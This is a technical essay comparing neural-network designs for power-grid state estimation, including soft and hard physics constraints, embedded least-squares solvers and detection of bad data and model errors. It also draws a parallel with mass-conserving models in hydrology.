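*Hard-Constrained Probabilistic Factor Graph Neural Network for Distribution System State Estimation* (Azam, Vanin and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in which comparing angle errors alone would lead an operator to choose the wrong estimator. On a three-phase low-voltage feeder with 258 buses, a graph neural network trained directly on true states had angle errors of 4.7 to 5.7 thousandths of a radian, depending on the phase, compared with 6.9 to 7.0 for the paper's own method. But its line-loading error was 168 to 175 percentage points,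 compared with 1.2 to 1.5 for the paper's method. At buses with no load or generation, where injections should be zero, its estimates implied injections of 64 kilowatts on average and 1,140 at worst.

### Soft constraints

A soft constraint adds the physics to the loss as a penalty:

loss = data error + λ × violation of the network equations

Researchers call the result a physics-informed neural network. It has the same inputs and outputs as direct regression and runs just as fast, because the equations are used only during training. They affect the output only through the learned weights.

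Falas, Asprou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Power System State Estimation using Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, give their networks the active and reactive power injected at every bus of two standard test grids, with 14 and 118 buses, and train them to return the complex voltages. Their loss has three parts, with weights that sum to one. One part is the squared voltage error. Another covers values that should stay constant, such as the regulated voltage at a generator. The physics part compares currents, which they get by multiplying the voltages by the admittance matrix Y, a table of the line constants and connections. It comes to

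average of |Y(V_est − V_true)|²

Since Y acts mostly on voltage differences between neighbouring buses, this term penalises the opposite-sign errors that the ordinary loss ignores. But it needs the true voltages, so I consider it a second measure of the data error rather than an independent check against the network equations. Adding the same voltage to every bus barely changes the currents, so the current term cannot determine the overall voltage level. This would explain why the network did badly when Falas and colleagues set the weight on the voltage error to zero.

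With good weights, the mean error under ordinary daily loads was 57% lower than an equally tuned plain network's on the 14-bus grid and 83% lower on the 118-bus grid. On unfamiliar events, the error was 8% lower for a large load increase after training on a generator shutdown, and 65% lower for a load drop after training on a rise in generation. For short circuits, it was about 21% lower on average, and the advantage shrank as the fault moved away from the one in the training data.

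Choosing λ is awkward. Return to the substation that feeds lines A and B, and suppose a network estimates the total supply s separately from the two loads. The loads come out at 50 and 40, so the power balance requires s = 90, but the data error alone favours 88. Minimising (s − 88)² + λ(s − 90)² gives

s = (88 + 90λ)/(1 + λ)

and a violation of 2/(1 + λ). That is 1 unit for λ = 1 and 0.2 for λ = 9, and no finite λ brings it to zero. Even this holds only for cases in the training set. On a new case nothing pushes the violation down.

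The weight λ also has no natural scale. An angle error of 0.001 radians across a reactance of 0.01 per unit produces a power error of 0.1 per unit, so the squared power error is 10,000 times the squared angle error. This ratio depends on the reactance, so the same λ can be negligible on one grid and overwhelming on another. Falas and colleagues searched all 66 combinations of their three weights in steps of 0.1, with ten training runs for each. Good results clustered where the voltage error had a weight of 10% to 20%, though many combinations did about equally well.

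Increasing λ may not help either. Ding and colleagues trained a soft-constraint network on a 300-bus system with penalty weights of 0.1, 1 and 10. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 10 increased the mean squared error in the state 25-fold without improving the fit to the readings, as the measurement residual rose from 0.44 to 0.50.

Habib's own design drops the data error and trains a graph network on the WLS objective, (z − h(f(z)))ᵀW(z − h(f(z))), so it needs no reference states. Habib reports that it is more accurate than WLS on networks of 14, 70 and 179 buses. Like WLS, it still needs pseudo-measurements where the readings don't determine the state.

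A soft constraint reduced the violation on the 258-bus feeder but did not eliminate it. The estimates from the penalty-trained network that Azam and colleagues used for comparison implied an average of 6.4 kilowatts at unconnected buses, a tenth of the figure for the plain graph network. The worst case was still 134 kilowatts, and the line-loading error was 22 to 23 percentage points.

### Learned pseudo-measurements

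The third design keeps the classical solver and uses a network g only to predict the missing readings. Training minimises the average of ‖g(z) − z_d‖², where z_d holds the readings that arrived too late. De La Varga and colleagues weight each predicted reading, or pseudo-measurement, by the inverse of its mean squared error on the training data.

The estimator now uses the measurement function h in live operation, and its output is the state that best fits the readings and the predictions together. The predictions still come from historical data, so they have the same limits as any prior. Their weights are averages over the training set, so weighted least squares (WLS) gives them the same weight on an unusual evening as on an ordinary one.

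The training loss also penalizes errors in all pseudo-measurements alike, although some affect the state estimate much more than others. An error does little harm if the pseudo-measurement nearly duplicates a live meter, but it goes straight into the estimate if the pseudo-measurement is the only information about some part of the grid.

### An estimator as a layer of the network

De La Varga and colleagues remove the mismatch by running WLS during training as well and scoring the state that comes out of it:

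loss = γ‖x̂ − x*‖² + (1 − γ)‖g(z) − z_d‖²

With γ = 0, this is the previous design. With γ = 1, only the final state matters, so the network can predict implausible readings as long as WLS computes a good state estimate from them. A value in between keeps the predictions plausible.

Training needs to know how x̂ changes when a predicted reading changes. One could differentiate every Gauss–Newton step in turn, but that means storing them all. Implicit differentiation uses only the condition that holds at the solution:

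1. At the WLS minimum, JᵀW(z − h(x̂)) = 0, where z now includes the predicted readings and J is the Jacobian of h at x̂ (the matrix H of the linear case).
2. If the readings change by a small amount dz, the estimate must move by some dx̂ that keeps this condition true. Ignoring the curvature of h, as Gauss–Newton does anyway, JᵀW(dz − J dx̂) = 0.
3. Solving for the change in the estimate gives dx̂ = (JᵀWJ)⁻¹JᵀW dz.

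The sensitivity matrix is (JᵀWJ)⁻¹JᵀW, and each entry is the change in one state variable per unit change in one reading. Training solves one linear system, (JᵀWJ)u = q, where q is the gradient of the loss with respect to x̂, and passes WJu back to the network, so it does not have to compute the full matrix. This backward step takes the same amount of computation however many Gauss–Newton steps the solver took. The method requires JᵀWJ to be invertible, so the pseudo-measurements must first make the system observable.

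The two-line substation shows what the matrix contains. Suppose that A's meter has a standard deviation of 1, a meter on the incoming supply has 2, and a pseudo-measurement for B has 10. The formula gives

b̂ = 0.952 (s − a) + 0.048 b_pseudo

With the vehicle chargers running, a = 50 and s = 145, while the pseudo-measurement is still 40. The estimate is 92.4, close to the true value of 95. An error of 10 in the pseudo-measurement changes the estimate by less than half a unit, so training does little to correct that prediction. If the supply meter fails, the estimate's sensitivity to the pseudo-measurement becomes 1 and the estimate falls to 40.

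During live operation, an operator could use the same matrix to identify displayed values that are really forecasts, because their sensitivity to a pseudo-measurement is near 1. Direct regression doesn't show how much of an estimate comes from meters and how much from history.

### What the embedded estimator gained

De La Varga and colleagues compared direct regression, learned pseudo-measurements and the embedded estimator on two simulated networks: the IEEE 30-bus system, which has loops and distributed generation, and the IEEE 33-bus feeder, which has neither. They varied the loads by up to 5%, 10% or 20% around their nominal values. For each network and level of variation, they generated 10,000 cases and used 7,000 for training, 1,500 for validation and 1,500 for testing.

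Each network also had three metering layouts. The 30-bus system had live voltage readings at nine, six or three buses, with angles at all but the reference bus. The 33-bus feeder had meters at the substation plus either flow meters on three branches, voltmeters at four line ends, or a single PMU partway along. This gave 18 settings, each repeated with five random splits of the data.

The table gives the root-mean-square errors on the 33-bus feeder, averaged over its nine settings.

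| Design | Voltage (10⁻³ p.u.) | Angle (10⁻³ rad) | Active injection (10⁻² p.u.) | Active line flow (10⁻² p.u.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct regression | 2.46 | 2.07 | 7.42 | 4.84 |
| Learned pseudo-measurements | 1.94 | 2.68 | 2.42 | 1.81 |
| Embedded, γ = 0.9 | 1.68 | 2.11 | 2.49 | 1.84 |
| Embedded, γ = 0.1 | 1.67 | 2.16 | 2.38 | 1.76 |

Direct regression estimates angles most accurately, by about 2%, but its errors in power injections and flows are two to three times those of the embedded estimator with γ = 0.1. In one setting, with 5% load variation and flow meters on the branches, its error in active injections was 20 times as large.

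The flow equation explains this, because flows depend on the differences in voltage and angle between neighbouring buses. A direct network makes its errors in the voltages and angles, and nothing in its loss keeps the errors at neighbouring buses similar. In the designs that use WLS, the errors start in the predicted powers. If the predicted load near the end of the feeder is a little too high, the solver lowers the voltage slightly at every bus along the way, by nearly the same amount at neighbouring buses. The estimate can then be wrong everywhere by a similar margin while the differences, and so the flows, stay close to the truth. Injections are sums of flows, so their errors are smaller too.

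On the 30-bus system, direct regression performed worst on every measure. Adding WLS after a separately trained neural network cut the errors by 45% to 68%. Training the two together improved the voltage estimates further in all 18 settings across both power systems, by 2.9% to 33.7%, but improved the active injections on the 30-bus system by less than 1%. Most of the benefit for power flows therefore comes from running WLS rather than from joint training. A utility that already has a pseudo-measurement network and a WLS solver would get more accurate estimates from joint training, mainly of voltages and angles, but the improvement shrinks when loads vary more.

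The choice of γ matters for the same reason. A high value tends to favour accuracy in the state variables, and a low value accuracy in the flows. Since operators act mainly on line loadings, the setting with the lowest state error may not suit them.

All of these tests used fixed networks, a correct model, and loads from the same distributions as the training loads.

### A convex layer

WLS on the full equations can stop at a local minimum or fail to converge. Ding and colleagues embed a different problem that avoids this. The troublesome parts of h are products such as V_iV_j cos θ. They treat each product as a variable of its own, which makes the measurement equations linear. The true products for a line satisfy

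(V_iV_j cos θ)² + (V_iV_j sin θ)² = V_i²V_j²

and they relax the equals sign to "at most". The relaxed problem is convex, meaning that any local minimum is also a global one, and standard solvers handle it reliably.

A solution of the relaxed problem may not correspond to any real set of voltages. The objective includes the grid's total power loss to push the solution back towards equality. It also uses absolute residuals instead of squared ones, so that a few bad readings have less influence, and training adjusts the weight of each measurement. Ordinary neural layers then convert the solution into voltages and angles, but nothing forces these layers to preserve the solver's fit. The physics therefore constrains the estimator's final output less tightly than the solver's solution.

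The tests of the layer covered eight systems with 9 to 1,354 buses and 2,000 simulated cases each, in which 15% of the readings had errors about 30 times the normal size. The layer had lower residuals than every other learned model on all eight systems, often by a large margin. On the 57-bus system, its residual score was 0.000003, compared with 0.037 for the best soft-constraint network.

The layer's state errors, however, were much larger than those of a plain network trained on squared error alone. On the same 57-bus system, the layer had a mean squared error of 0.00077, against 0.00001 for the plain network. On the 300-bus system, the errors were 0.126 and 0.002. The square root of 0.126 is about 0.35, which is very large for voltages near 1 per unit or angles in radians.

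I would not treat the tiny residuals as proof of a good fit, because the score multiplies each residual by a weight that training can shrink. The reported power losses are also suspicious. On the 14-bus system, the total loss is about 0.13 in the estimates from the two most accurate networks but 0.00009 in the layer's estimate, more than a thousand times lower. A grid that delivers power has losses, so an estimate with almost none implies far too little current, although Ding and colleagues count a low value as good. Perhaps the penalty on losses pulled the solution down while the learned weights hid the resulting misfit. Computing the residuals with the same fixed weights for every method would show whether the weights hid a misfit.

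They also compared the layer with a soft-constraint network under three levels of observability. In the first case, every reading is available. In the second, the only readings are voltage magnitudes at every bus and flows on just enough lines to connect all the buses, which determines the state with no redundancy. The third removes 20% of those voltages and 30% of those flows, so the state is unobservable. The table shows on how many of the eight systems each method did better.

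| Readings | Layer has lower state error | Soft constraint has lower state error | Layer has lower residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Just enough | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Too few | 1 | 7 | 7 |

As readings are lost, the layer still has lower residuals than the soft-constraint network, but its state estimates are less accurate. On the 300-bus system in the unobservable case, its mean squared error was 13 times that of the soft-constraint network. Ding and colleagues reasonably describe the layer's behaviour there as graceful degradation, since a conventional solver would typically return no estimate. But residuals do not reflect errors in directions of the state that the readings leave undetermined, so they are a poor basis for choosing between methods in this case.

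### Hard constraints

A hard constraint is built into the estimator's structure so that every output satisfies it. It suits only facts that are exactly true, such as the zero injection at a bus with no load or generator. The 258-bus feeder has 134 such buses. A voltmeter reading is noisy, so forcing the estimate to match it exactly would copy the meter's error into the estimated state.

Azam and colleagues constrain only these. A graph neural network first turns the readings into a provisional state μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which expresses how uncertain that state is. A second layer then looks for the state that minimises

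½(z − h(x))ᵀR⁻¹(z − h(x)) + ½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), subject to c(x) = 0

where R is the covariance of the meter errors and c(x) lists the implied injections at the unconnected buses. The first term is ordinary WLS. The second pulls the answer towards the network's proposal, and pulls harder when the network is more certain. (This is the version for Gaussian errors. For other error distributions the layer changes the measurement weights at each step.)

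The layer takes only three Gauss–Newton steps, which may not reach a well-defined solution when there are few meters. The design therefore avoids implicit differentiation, which assumes that the solver has converged to one. Instead, it takes the gradient at the final estimate, discards the part that would push the state off the constraint, and passes the rest back to the network. This approximation takes little compute. Training scores the result on how probable it makes the readings, so this design also needs no true states.

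On the 258-bus feeder, the average constraint violation was 3 × 10⁻¹³ kilowatts, which is rounding error. Three steps cannot guarantee this for a nonlinear constraint, but they were enough in every test case. WLS violated the same constraints by 0.001 kilowatts on average and 0.007 at worst, a difference too small to matter to an operator. The improvement that matters is over the soft-constraint network, whose violation was 134 kilowatts.

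It is less clear that the estimates are good because of this exactness. Azam and colleagues removed the parts of their design one after another on a smaller feeder with 43 buses. Dropping the hard constraints roughly doubled the voltage error, from 0.0008 to 0.0017 per unit, but raised the line-loading error only from 0.60 to 0.70 percentage points. Removing the solver layer, the last step, raised the loading error from 0.81 to 1.95 percentage points. Line-flow estimates therefore improved more from fitting the readings through h while the estimator runs than from the hard constraints, much as in the 33-bus results.

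### Cost, convergence and the network model

The tighter designs cost more to run. The times below come from different machines and grids, so only the orders of magnitude mean much.

| Design | Where physics acts | Live computation | If the solver struggles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct regression | Nowhere | One network pass | No solver, always an answer |
| Soft constraint | Training only | 0.01–0.12 ms | No solver, always an answer |
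| Pseudo-measurements with WLS | Live use | Network pass plus WLS | May give no estimate |
| Embedded WLS | Training and live use | Network pass plus WLS | May give no estimate |
| Convex layer | Training and live use | 0.8–348 ms | Convex problem, rarely fails |
| Hard constraints | Training and live use | About 57 ms for 258 buses | Gives the result of the third step |

The convex layer's longest run time is for 1,354 buses. This is about ten times faster than the classical robust estimator, which took 3.6 seconds in the same tests, but about ten times too slow for PMUs that report every 33 milliseconds. Training takes much longer. At that size, one pass through the data took 48 minutes, compared with a minute and a half for the soft-constraint network, and Ding and colleagues train for 100 passes, or roughly 80 hours. A general-purpose solver given the same constraints as the hard-constrained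 estimator took 1.4 seconds, and the estimator was 25 times faster.

The two WLS designs can still fail visibly when the network map is wrong, as MISO's estimator did in 2003. The hard-constrained estimator returns the result of its third step regardless, so an engineer who wants to be warned of a failure has to add a check that the last step was small and the constraints hold.

All of these designs depend on a network model, if only through their training states. The effect of an error in that model depends on the kind of error. Azam and colleagues found that changing the impedance of each line by up to 20% hardly changed their estimator's voltage error, but assigning five of the feeder's seven customers to the wrong phase increased it by a factor of up to 4.6.

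Switching is the more common problem. A soft constraint builds the network equations into the weights during training, so after a line opens, the estimator keeps reflecting the old layout until someone retrains it. A design that uses h in live operation can use the new layout at the next scan. Azam and colleagues tested such a design on a 14-bus network, opening some lines and closing others without retraining. The estimator's errors grew with each switch, but more slowly than those of a plain graph network. The solver had the correct new layout in those tests, but in a control room it has the correct layout only if the line's status has reached the model.

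## What physical consistency proves and what it does not

Engineers build network equations into an estimator because they expect an estimate that obeys the physics to be safer to act on. Under the right conditions they can prove it. Let C be the set of all states that are physically consistent with the live readings. If the physical model is right and every meter is within its tolerance, the true state x lies in C. A consistent estimate x̂ lies in C too, so

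‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ the largest distance between any two states in C

This bound is useful only if C is small and contains the true state. Too few meters make C large, and wrong readings or a wrong model can shift it away from the true state.

### The case for consistency

Even a loose bound rules out absurd estimates. The unconstrained network's estimates for the 258-bus feeder implied more than a megawatt at a bus with nothing connected to it, and a hard constraint makes such an output impossible.

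Physics can also stand in for data. Le, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic State Estimation from Sparse PMUs via Physics-Informed Graph Neural Operators*, estimate how the rotors of a grid's generators swing against one another in the seconds after a short circuit, when PMUs monitor only a few of the machines. Each rotor obeys the swing equation

M dω/dt = P_m − P_e − Dω

where ω is the deviation of its speed from normal, M its inertia, P_m the mechanical power driving it, P_e the electrical power it delivers and D its damping. P_e depends on the rotor angles of all the machines, so the motion of a measured generator carries information about the unmeasured ones. This lets the network learn without any true states, because training compares its output only with the PMU samples. When Le and colleagues replaced the equations with a network layer that produced the trajectories directly,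 the estimator failed on their 9-bus test system.

The most practical advantage of the check is that it does not require knowing the true state. A control room can compute z − h(x̂) on every scan, but it can rarely measure the estimate's accuracy. A mismatch well beyond meter error means that the estimate, a reading or the model is wrong.

### Many states, one set of readings

In the two-line substation, C contained every possible load on the unmetered line, so consistency did not limit the error in estimating that load. The same happens with moving generators, even when the equations are exactly right.

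Le and colleagues compare two estimators that both obey the swing equations. In their "hard" network, a neural network estimates the initial angle and speed of every machine from three seconds of PMU data, and a numerical integrator then solves the equations from that starting point. Moving-horizon estimation (MHE), the classical alternative, runs a new search for the best-fitting starting point in each window. On a 39-bus system with ten generators, three PMUs and a perfect model, the average angle error at the unmeasured machines was 1.36° for MHE and 0.80° for the network.

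Both methods used the same correct equations, so the equations cannot explain that difference. Many trajectories fit a short, noisy window about equally well. MHE returns the one with the smallest misfit, while the network tends to return one that resembles its training scenarios. With two more PMUs, MHE did as well as a retrained version of the learned estimator. On a 118-bus system, where the methods had to estimate 106 initial values from the measurements of eight PMUs, MHE's error was about three times the hard network's. Giving MHE a prior fitted to the training states closed most of the gap between it and the best learned estimator.

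### Errors that agree with one another

More meters shrink C, but they do not guarantee that it contains the true state. Take a fully observable linear system, with z = Hx + e. The WLS estimate is x̂ = Gz, where G = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW, and multiplying out shows that GH is the identity matrix. Now suppose the measurement errors happen to include an extra term Hc, for some vector c. The new estimate x̂′ and the new residuals r′ are

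x̂′ = G(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

r′ = (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c)

r′ = z − Hx̂ = r

The estimate shifts by c, but every residual is unchanged. The chi-squared and largest-normalised-residual tests use only the residuals, so neither can detect the shift. For the nonlinear equations of a real grid, this result holds approximately when c is small.

Most errors are only partly of this form. Cooper, Bretas and colleagues (2022), in *High Impedance Fault Detection Through Quasi-Static State Estimation*, split any error e with the matrix K = HG:

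e = Ke + (I − K)e

The first part, Ke, goes straight into the estimate and never appears in the residuals, which consist of the second part. For an error in a single meter i, the diagonal entry K_ii is the share of the error missing from that meter's own residual. Cooper and colleagues simulated a 33-bus feeder with 195 measurements, three for every unknown. For the readings they list, K_ii is between 0.18 and 0.91. When K_ii is 0.18, a lone error must be 3.3 times the meter's standard deviation for the normalised residual to reach the usual threshold of 3, and when K_ii is 0.91, it must be nearly ten times.

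Normalising partly offsets this masking, but only when there is a single error. Power engineers call errors that are consistent with one another "interacting and conforming" bad data. *SOCP Convex Relaxation-Based Simultaneous State Estimation and Bad Data Identification* (2018) tests this case on a three-bus system with two bad readings. The largest-normalised-residual test found both readings when their errors disagreed but missed both when the errors conformed. A method that estimates the state and the bad data together found them even when they conformed.

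A maintenance error can produce a wrong estimate that passes the consistency check, without any attack. Suppose three meters measure the flow on one line, each with a standard deviation of 1 megawatt, and the true flow is 100 megawatts. Two of them take their signal from the same current transformer, a device that steps the current down for metering. After maintenance, someone enters the transformer's ratio incorrectly, and both meters now read 80. Weighted least squares (WLS) gives an estimate of 86.7. The normalised residuals are 8.2 at each bad meter and 16.3 at the good one, so the software discards the good meter, runs again and returns 80 with zero residuals. If the line's limit is 90 megawatts, the screen shows a loading of 89% when the line is actually overloaded by 11%. A search for the estimate that implies the fewest bad readings would also return 80.

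### Corrupted inputs and a learned prior

In *Learning Without Adversarial Training*, Falas, Asprou and colleagues (2026) tested how far training on past states protects a learned estimator against corrupted readings on the 118-bus system. Their neural network takes the power injections at every bus and returns voltages and angles. They trained it on 14,822 uncorrupted snapshots, then gave it injections falsified in one zone of 10 to 16 buses. The false readings still agreed with the power network's equations to within normal residuals. The researchers scored each estimate against the true state.

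The network is a soft-constraint design. Its novelty is that training sets the balance between physics and data, so nobody has to choose λ by hand. The loss has four components L_m, for active power, reactive power, voltage and angle, and each gets a trainable number s_m:

loss = Σ (½ e^(−2s_m) L_m + s_m)

For a given L_m, the best weight e^(−2s_m) is 1/L_m, so a component gains weight as its error falls. The added s_m stops training from shrinking every weight to zero. A further penalty discourages the total physics weight from dropping below the data weight. In practice, the physics terms dominated for about the first 20 of 100 passes through the data. Their weight then settled at about 0.38 of the data weight.

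Falas and colleagues compared the adaptive network with one whose fixed weights they had tuned in advance, and with a "frozen" network that used the adaptive network's final weights from the start. The table averages the absolute errors in voltage (per unit) and angle (radians) over three zones.

| Corrupted readings | Adaptive weights | Fixed weights | Frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residuals within normal limits | 0.0040 | 0.0064 | 0.0117 |
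| Residuals also match the original pattern | 0.0068 | 0.0176 | 0.0264 |

Over both rows, the adaptive network's error was 55% lower than the fixed-weight network's and 72% lower than the frozen network's. It had the lowest error in every zone. The frozen network's high error suggests that changing the balance during training matters more than the final weights.

All three networks include the physics terms, so the 55% measures the benefit of balancing those terms well and is little evidence of the benefit of including them. The adaptive network also reached the lowest training loss, so some of its advantage may come from better estimation in general. The averages cover all 118 buses, and if the errors were concentrated in the falsified zone, they would be roughly 7 to 12 times the average there.

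The false injections describe a state that the grid could actually be in, and an estimator that solved the network equations perfectly would return that state. A learned estimator that stays closer to the truth does so by discounting its inputs in favour of its history. This discounting would produce an error if the same readings arrived because the grid really had changed. The six test sets contain only corrupted readings, so they cannot be used to measure that error.

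### When the model is wrong

The same algebra covers an incorrect model. Suppose the readings come from a grid whose true matrix is H + D, while the estimator uses H. Then

z = (H + D)x + e = Hx + (Dx + e)

and the model error acts like an extra meter error Dx. The part KDx moves the estimate without affecting the residuals, and the part (I − K)Dx shows up in them. Because the error is proportional to the state, an outdated parameter that does no harm on a quiet night may matter a good deal at peak load.

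A misreported switch can cause an error that lies entirely in the hidden part. Two identical lines, each rated at 80 megawatts, feed a load of 100 megawatts, and the only meter is at the load. One line is open, but the model shows it as closed. The estimator assigns 50 megawatts to each line, which fits the meter and conserves power. The remaining line actually carries all 100 megawatts, 25% above its rating. PMUs at both ends would expose the error, because the angle difference across the remaining line is twice the value in the model.

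Outdated line parameters can mislead an operator even when the estimated state is correct. Suppose engineers install a series capacitor that lowers a line's effective reactance from 0.10 to 0.08 per unit, but the database keeps the old value. If PMUs measure an angle difference of 0.10 radians across the line, the software divides that angle by the old reactance and displays a flow of 100 megawatts, when the line is carrying 125 megawatts.

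With enough spare readings, a wrong model produces a recognisable pattern of residuals. A faulty meter usually produces one residual that stands out, whereas an error in a line's constants raises several, because those constants enter the equations for the flow at each end of the line and for the injections at both buses. Cooper and colleagues use this to find high-impedance faults, such as a fallen conductor on dry ground, which draw too little current to trip ordinary protection. In one simulation the fault added only 3.4 amperes to a current of 20.4. Six normalised errors passed the threshold, all at the affected bus or on the lines next to it. The largest, at 12.6, was for the active power injected at that bus, and it remained the largest in every repetition with different noise. Few real feeders have three synchronised measurements per unknown, though, and with less redundancy, more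 of the error does not show up in the residuals.

### Obeying the wrong equations

Le and colleagues tested how a strictly consistent estimator performs as its model gets worse. Alongside the hard network, they built a "soft" one that adds a learned correction to each machine's acceleration, with a penalty to keep the correction small. The test system has 9 buses and three generators. One generator is the known reference, one has a PMU, and the estimators must infer the state of the third. To create a model error of 5%, they changed every inertia, damping constant, internal voltage and reactance by a random amount of up to 5%, while the estimators kept the nominal values.

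The table gives the average angle error, in degrees, at the unmeasured machine over 50 simulated faults. Ignoring the readings and assuming that nothing moved gives an error of 6.3° to 7.5°.

| Model error | Hard network | Soft network | MHE, hard equations | Kalman smoother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 5% | 1.27 | 0.59 | 1.24 | 0.64 |
| 7% | 1.54 | 0.68 | 1.50 | 0.81 |
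| 10% | 2.33 | 0.94 | 2.28 | 0.95 |
| 15% | 3.46 | 1.64 | 3.47 | 1.37 |
| 20% | 4.12 | 2.23 | 4.16 | 1.72 |

The hard network satisfies the nominal swing equations in every row, so it would pass a check against them each time, even as its error grows more than tenfold. The soft network violates the nominal equations by design, and its error is about half the hard network's or less whenever the model is wrong. The classical MHE deteriorates just as the hard network does, so the cause is the strict constraint, not machine learning.

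A Kalman smoother predicts the state from the model, corrects the prediction at each reading, and then makes a backward pass through the window. It can also depart from the nominal trajectory. The smoother and the soft network are statistically tied up to 10% model error, except at 7%, where the soft network is better. At 15% and 20%, the smoother is clearly better. Le and colleagues tuned the smoother's settings on the test scenarios themselves, which favours it, and the 15% and 20% errors lie outside the ±8% range on which they trained the networks. A more elaborate smoother, which estimates the errors in inertia, damping and internal voltage along with the state, beat the soft network at every error level but needed more computation. This approach benefits from knowing which parameters might be wrong.

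The smoother's advantage did not carry over to larger systems. On a four-machine system with one PMU, its error was between 5.1° and 7.0°, compared with 1.0° to 2.9° for the soft network. On the 118-bus system, with an 8% model error, the smoother's error was 0.86° and the soft network's was 0.70°. Strict physics still helps when the model is exact. On the 39-bus system without model error, the hard network's error was 0.80° and the soft network's was 0.87°.

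A flexible correction is also risky because it can absorb any misfit, whatever the cause. When the PMU on the 9-bus system reported a voltage phasor instead of the rotor angle, the soft network treated a bias in the predicted phasor as a change in the generators' motion. At 7% model error, its angle error reached 9.4°, which was worse than assuming that nothing moved. Making the penalty on the correction 100 times larger reduced the angle error to 2.9°.

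Le and colleagues also measured how far the hard network's strictly consistent trajectory was from the PMU samples. They used that misfit to blend the two networks, giving the soft one more weight as the misfit grew. On the 39-bus system, the blend beat both networks when the model was exact or had 7% error, and matched the soft network at 15% and 20% error. The misfit of a strictly consistent estimate is therefore evidence about the model's accuracy. These results all come from simulation, and the tests did not include a misreported switch.

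### The mass-conservation debate in hydrology

Hydrologists have argued for several years about whether strict physical constraints improve a learned model. Their rainfall-runoff models predict a river's flow from the rain and snow that fall on its catchment. The change in a catchment's stored water equals inflow minus outflow, but rain gauges are inaccurate and groundwater crosses catchment boundaries, so the measured water may not balance. In 2020 the hydrologist Keith Beven suggested that enforcing conservation of water might therefore not help deep learning.

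In *MC-LSTM*, Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021) modified a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard network for time series, so that its memory cells hold amounts of water and its internal operations can only move that water around. An ordinary LSTM was still slightly more accurate, scoring 0.737 against 0.726 on the Nash–Sutcliffe scale, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Conservation was useful within the modified design, since performance fell when they let the step that moves water between cells create or destroy it.

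In *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023) directly tested the effect of enforcing mass conservation, using data from 530 US catchments. They used two rainfall datasets, Daymet and NLDAS, whose long-term totals disagree, so at least one had to be biased. Their benchmark was the Sacramento model, a conventional conceptual model.

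| Rainfall data | Ordinary LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | Sacramento model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet, probably too high in the east | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Frame and colleagues conclude that strict conservation reduces skill somewhat but explains only a small part of the gap between conventional models and deep learning. By a related score, the ordinary LSTM did better in most catchments with Daymet data, while the mass-conserving LSTM did better in most with NLDAS data. This fits a mild form of Beven's idea, since the constrained model did relatively better with the less biased data.

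The mass-conserving network can handle excess rainfall because some of its cells collect water that never reaches the river, representing evaporation and other unmeasured losses. It has no way to add missing water. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Mass Conservation Relaxed (MCR) LSTM Model for Streamflow Simulation Across CONUS*, added a path that can also bring water in. Across 531 US catchments, their version outperformed the strict one but not the ordinary LSTM. *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling of Catchment-Scale Precipitation-Storage-Runoff Dynamics* (2025) reports that relaxing a different kind of conserving network improved results in 71% of catchments and raised the median score from 0.72 to 0.76. Some of the gain came from extra water that compensated for the model not representing snow.

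The follow-up, *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), shows how such a repair works internally. Its strict and relaxed models cover a snowy watershed in Colorado on a 4-kilometre grid, and both were trained only on river-gauge data. At the outlet, the strict model scored 0.76 and the relaxed one 0.81, compared with 0.78 for a conventional process-based model. Both scores look respectable, and the strict model accounts for all the water.

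Snow in the watershed builds up until about April and feeds the river in May and June. But both models discarded much of the winter precipitation through the channel meant for evaporation and other losses, with a peak around February. The strict model ran short of water in the melt season and underestimated the river's flow. The relaxed model created new water in May and June, so it predicted the flow better without storing the snow any more realistically.

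Training may be part of the cause. Each training example starts with empty stores and, in the strict model, covers only 60 days, so January's snow is missing from the model when it predicts the flow in June. A water balance can therefore close within every window and still omit the basin's main store of water. The relaxed model's examples covered 180 days, which may account for some of its advantage.

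### Which claims a check can support

A failed check shows that at least one of the estimate, the readings and the model is wrong. An operator can act on that without knowing the true state, provided the check's threshold allows for ordinary meter noise.

Passing a physical consistency check supports claims about the output itself, such as "no estimate this month implied more than 1 kilowatt at an unconnected bus." To claim that "the displayed loading of this line is within 5% of the true value," engineers also need to show that the live meters determine the flow on the line, that switch positions and line constants come from a source they have checked independently, and that a plausible error in a meter or the model would be detectable.

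They can test that last condition in advance. For each line, they simulate an outage while leaving the line in service in the estimator's model, then record how far the important flow estimates move and whether the residuals trigger an alarm. They can do the same for outdated line constants and for meters that share a transformer or a clock. A large movement without an alarm is the worrying result, and it shows where the grid needs another meter or a second, independent report of a switch's position.

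## Why test accuracy does not show safe operation

A physical consistency check does not show how far an estimate is from the truth, so developers measure that separately. They set aside cases whose true states they know, run the estimator on the readings and report the average error. Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues (2022) explain in *Closing the Loop* that this score is a fair forecast of average performance if the test cases have the same statistics as live operation. If they do not, a model can score very well and still perform badly in service, and people will trust it too much. Either way, the score is a statistical summary and guarantees nothing about any particular case the model has not seen.

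### Averages and limits

Suppose the operator of a feeder with 100 buses must keep every voltage at or above 0.95 per unit. At 99 of the buses, the estimate is off by 0.0005. At the last one, the true voltage is 0.945 and the estimate is 0.955. The mean error is

(99 × 0.0005 + 0.010) / 100 ≈ 0.0006 per unit

This is an excellent score, but the operator sees every bus within limits and does nothing about the one that is not.

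A second estimator reads 0.003 too low at every bus. Its mean error is five times that of the first, but it reads 0.942 at the last bus and raises the alarm. It would also raise a false alarm at any bus whose true value is between 0.950 and 0.953. Ranking the two by mean error puts the worse one for this operator first, because mean error does not depend on the direction of an error or on how close the true value is to the limit.

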